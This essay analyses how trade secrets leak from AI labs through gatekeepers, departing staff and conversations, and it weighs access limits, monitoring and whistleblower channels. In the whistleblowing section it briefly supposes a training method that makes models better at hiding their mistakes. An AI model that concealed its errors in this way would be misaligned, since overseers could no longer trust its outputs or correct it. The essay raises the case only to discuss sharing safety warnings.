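Gatekeepers would have to leak about seven times as much per conversation as other people to account for half of the total. If they know three times as much as other people, they still leak slightly less as a group than the other external stars. But there are only 20 gatekeepers, so each one leaks more than twice as much as another external star and about 11 times as much as an ordinary employee. Time spent helping a gatekeeper be careful would therefore do more good than the same time spent on anyone else, although a lab that helped only gatekeepers would leave 70% of the leaks unaddressed.

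This model covers only conversations. It leaves out people who copy files or take what they know to a new employer.

### One secret and fifty people

A lab may care more about whether one particular secret leaks than about these shares. Suppose 50 people know the secret and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 keep it is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of a leak is about 39%. If three of the 50 are well connected and each has a 10% chance of disclosing it instead, the chance of a leak rises to about 55%.

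| Who knows the secret | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 50 people at 1% | 39% |
| 47 people at 1% and three at 10% | 55% |
| The same 50, after the three become half as likely to disclose it | 47% |
| 47 people at 1%, with the three excluded | 38% |
| Ten people, including the three | 32% |
| Ten people at 1% | 10% |

Excluding the three people lowers the risk to 38%, but persuading them to be as careful as their colleagues would lower it to 39%. By excluding them, the lab would give up their help with the project to reduce the risk by one more percentage point. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 47 ordinary members, so a much smaller circle would reduce the risk more, provided the riskiest people aren't in it.

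The 1% is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated disclosure rates from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The estimates ranged from about four in a million per person per year, for the American surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, to about one in 4,000, for flawed forensic work at the FBI. At the higher rate, a secret known to 50 people would have only about a 1.2% chance of leaking in a year.

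Grimes deliberately made his estimates low. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about the surveillance program, although far fewer probably did. His leakers also went public, often at great personal risk, while an AI researcher could tell one friend at a competitor and face no consequences. But he used only secrets that came out, which makes his estimates too high for secrets in general. The right figure for an AI lab could be far from 1% in either direction, but the options in the table would stay in the same order even if every person's chance of leaking were 40 times lower.

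### When people's decisions are linked

The calculation also assumes that people disclose independently of one another. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses Charles Pigden's idea that people are more likely to reveal a secret when they stand to gain a lot and lose little. What they stand to gain or lose can change for everyone at once, for instance when a competitor offers the whole team much higher salaries.

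Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would disclose the secret, but in the tenth year each of the 50 people has a 10% chance of doing so. Each person's average risk is still 1% a year. The overall chance of a leak in a given year falls from 39% to 10%, because the leaks are now concentrated in the same year. In that tenth year a leak is almost certain, and on average five people disclose the secret.

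Preventing the bad year is now the better protection, because it would remove the yearly risk, whereas cutting the circle to ten people would only reduce it from 10% to 7%. More generally, if each of 50 people has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year could be anywhere from 1% (if they all leak together or not at all) to 50% (if no two ever leak in the same year).

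*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same kind of model and describes it as memoryless, meaning the risk of a leak doesn't depend on how long someone has already kept the secret. That assumption is doubtful in a lab, where the risk probably jumps when someone changes jobs.

A smaller circle also works best if the lab creates it before people learn the secret, because people who lose access to a project still remember what they learned. Grimes first calculated that a conspiracy's chance of exposure would eventually fall as members died or left, but his *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations, and the cumulative chance now never falls. He had also warned that removing people might change how likely each person is to talk, and someone who resents losing access might well talk more.

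### Whether AI research needs a translator

There is a good argument that gatekeepers hardly matter for leaks from AI labs. AI research may be universal work, in which specialists at different organizations share terms and methods. Katz and Tushman wrote that people on research projects must in a sense "be their own gatekeepers", because they can't rely on others for outside information. If this is true of AI researchers, hundreds of them could explain a new method directly to someone at another lab, and focusing protections on a few well-connected people would do little to prevent leaks.

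The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Katz and Tushman's result for research is based on five projects with gatekeepers. Universal work also removes just one reason for contact to be concentrated. It may still be concentrated because some people travel more, have worked at more places, or like talking.

Much of what an AI lab knows is probably local. Katz and Tushman pointed out that firms in the same industry can face similar problems but define their solutions very differently. Two labs may train similar models on different chips, with different software and data, so a setting that prevents failures at one may do nothing at the other. An engineer could describe such a fix to someone from a competitor over dinner without giving them anything usable. The competitor might need someone who could translate it, or have to hire the engineer.

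This kind of leak brings information into another lab, and the gatekeeper research applies most directly to the lab that receives it. If Ruth worked for the competitor, she might hear a remark about a training failure and know which of her colleagues had the same problem. The person who made the remark might be an ordinary engineer with one friend outside the lab.

A competitor can learn an insight that fits in a sentence without needing someone to translate it or hiring someone who knows it. In CFR's 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a published example, the Chinchilla finding, which led developers to train smaller models on more data with the same computing power. Before it was published, anyone who had heard the result could have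 passed it on, even without understanding why it was true. A failed experiment can be just as easy to describe, and hearing about it could save a competitor months.

We should expect different kinds of knowledge to leak through different people. Lab-specific engineering knowledge is most likely to leave with people who change jobs, while general research methods could leak through any researcher who talks to peers. The risk of a one-sentence insight leaking may depend more on how many people have heard it than on who they are.

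### Narrower access

Limiting who learns a secret is the most obvious protection for short insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, designed against attackers ranging from an amateur to a government spending up to $1 billion on one operation. At the second level, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third level adds codewords, lists of authorized people, and a separate confidentiality agreement for each group of secrets. At the fifth level, people who work on the most sensitive secrets can't access secrets from any other group and may have to live on site.

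They consider the second level cheap, but expect the third to restrict daily work noticeably and the highest two to change how a company operates. Nobody has measured how many leaks each level would prevent. The experts they consulted largely agreed that strict measures would improve security and be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

OpenAI has tried a version of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times, only colleagues with permission could discuss the o1 reasoning model with the people developing it. The changes, also covered in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), made it harder for teams to work together, and the company later eased them. We don't know whether they prevented any leaks.

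Narrower access can also stop useful information from coming in. If Ruth's company had kept knowledge of the late drift within Daniel's team, she would have had lunch with the chemist and forgotten about the rubber. A lab could reduce this loss by telling well-connected staff which problems other teams have, but not how those teams are trying to solve them. This won't always work, because sometimes the problem itself reveals what a lab is planning.

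Access limits also have to cover AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could show engineers methods from projects they have no permission to see. A lab that gives everyone an assistant with this access might undo its work to separate its teams.

### Support for well-connected staff

People who often talk to outsiders need to know what they can safely say. A lab could brief them before conferences on which topics have become sensitive, and give them someone to call when they aren't sure. In the example with 50 people, making the three riskiest half as likely to disclose the secret reduces the yearly chance of a leak from 55% to 47%. That is a modest gain, but it takes little effort and lets all three keep working on the project.

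No study has tested whether such briefings prevent leaks. Bouty's interviews suggest that experienced researchers make fewer careless mistakes but also share more on purpose, so a briefing that only made staff more confident could increase leaks.

Singling people out has its own drawbacks. If Ruth learned that she was on a list of likely leakers, she might stop going to conferences or look for another job. It would be better to offer the help to anyone who is about to travel, speak in public or work with another company. This would also reach external stars like Priya, who wouldn't be on a list of gatekeepers, and the lab wouldn't need to keep a sensitive list of names.

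A stricter lab might forbid most outside contact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include advance approval for foreign travel at their fourth level and tighter travel limits at their fifth. These rules would prevent some leaks, but they would most restrict the people who bring in the most outside information. In the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied, development projects with gatekeepers got better ratings, so such restrictions could harm a lab more than they help it.

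Routing all outside contact through a few approved people probably wouldn't solve this, because the company that appointed staff to bring in technology found that they didn't pass it on effectively.

### Retention

For lab-specific knowledge, retaining staff may matter more than controlling what they say in social conversations. Suppose 50 people know a secret and nine of them leave during the year, which matches the 18% attrition estimated for OpenAI. If each leaver has a 10% chance of giving the secret to a competitor and everyone else has a 1% chance, the chance of a leak is 74%. If only five leave, it is 62%. The 10% is another assumption, but the example shows that a widely known secret can remain at high risk even after a big improvement in retention.

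People also leave for reasons other than pay. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left after seven years to pursue research that was hard to do there. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders had rejected requests for more computing power and staff. Nothing in the report suggests that Tworek disclosed any secrets. A lab might prevent this kind of departure by reserving some computing power for its researchers' own ideas, though this would leave less for its main products.

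Gatekeepers seemed to help retain junior staff in the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied. If well-connected supervisors do the same in AI labs, restricting them could drive out some junior staff, who would take with them knowledge the lab wants to keep.

When someone leaves, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a formal exit process in which the company ends the person's access, recovers devices, and reminds them of their continuing obligations. A general reminder may not help someone who honestly thinks of a failed experiment as experience instead of a secret. Specific examples would be clearer, but they would also tell a departing employee what the lab considers most valuable. It would be safer to explain what counts as a secret while people are still working on the project.

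### Clear rules

Rules can help honest people only if they cover the questions that come up in conversation. A researcher can't work out from "Don't share confidential information" whether it is safe to mention that a popular method failed. A better rule might let researchers discuss published work and general research interests, but not unpublished results, settings, or which approaches the lab has abandoned.

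The evidence for this is also indirect, because neither Bouty's interviews nor the study of rules for handling secrets counted leaks. Rules go out of date quickly in AI, because a method that was secret in March may be in a competitor's paper by June. If the lab still forbids people to discuss it, they may start ignoring the other rules.

### Monitoring

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that learns each employee's normal behavior and flags unusual activity, along with alerts when information moves between restricted projects. These measures could catch someone who downloads thousands of files, as Ding did at Google, but they would do much less to stop leaks through conversations at conferences.

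False alarms are likely because few employees leak. Suppose five of a lab's 1,000 employees leak in a year, and the software flags four of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 54 people, about 50 of whom had not leaked.

Many of those 50 could be gatekeepers, who travel, meet outsiders and ask about other teams' work, as a spy inside the company might. Investigators who know this could treat an alert as a reason to ask a polite question. If they treat it as evidence of guilt, staff will learn that they put themselves at risk by helping other teams.

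At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include monitoring the content of staff communications and requiring staff to report relationships that could create conflicts of interest or make them vulnerable to coercion. These measures intrude on the private lives of people who have done nothing wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe giving people slightly different versions of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. This can trace some leaks that ordinary monitoring misses, but staff may waste time on an experiment because someone deliberately changed a number in the instructions.

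### Safety findings and whistleblowing

All of these protections could also block information that should be shared. Under the need-to-know approach that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff must justify sharing sensitive research more widely. For example, a researcher might discover that a secret training method makes models better at hiding their mistakes. Other labs may be using something similar and would benefit from a warning, but the researcher may not be able to explain the danger without describing the method. A lab could give its reviewers a short deadline for such cases and ask them to remove the sensitive details instead of blocking the whole warning.

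Whistleblowing is harder to protect, because it can look exactly like a leak. An insider disclosed each of the three scandals that Grimes studied. In one, the United States Public Health Service had for decades withheld penicillin from men with syphilis. Monitoring that discourages employees from giving a training method to a competitor would also discourage them from giving evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator. Compartmentalization could prevent them from noticing the wrongdoing at all, if each person saw only a harmless-looking part of it.

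Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving staff a way to report security concerns without fear of retaliation. A lab would also need a similar channel for concerns about its own conduct, and an internal one may not be enough. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic problems, first wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them.

A lab could therefore allow employees to take safety concerns to a regulator or an independent evaluator, including any confidential details needed to explain them. More people would then know some secrets. If five evaluators joined the original 50 people who know a secret, and each person had a 1% chance of disclosing it in a year, the yearly risk of a leak would rise from 39% to 42%. Many safety concerns could be explained without revealing the secret method, which would not add to this risk.
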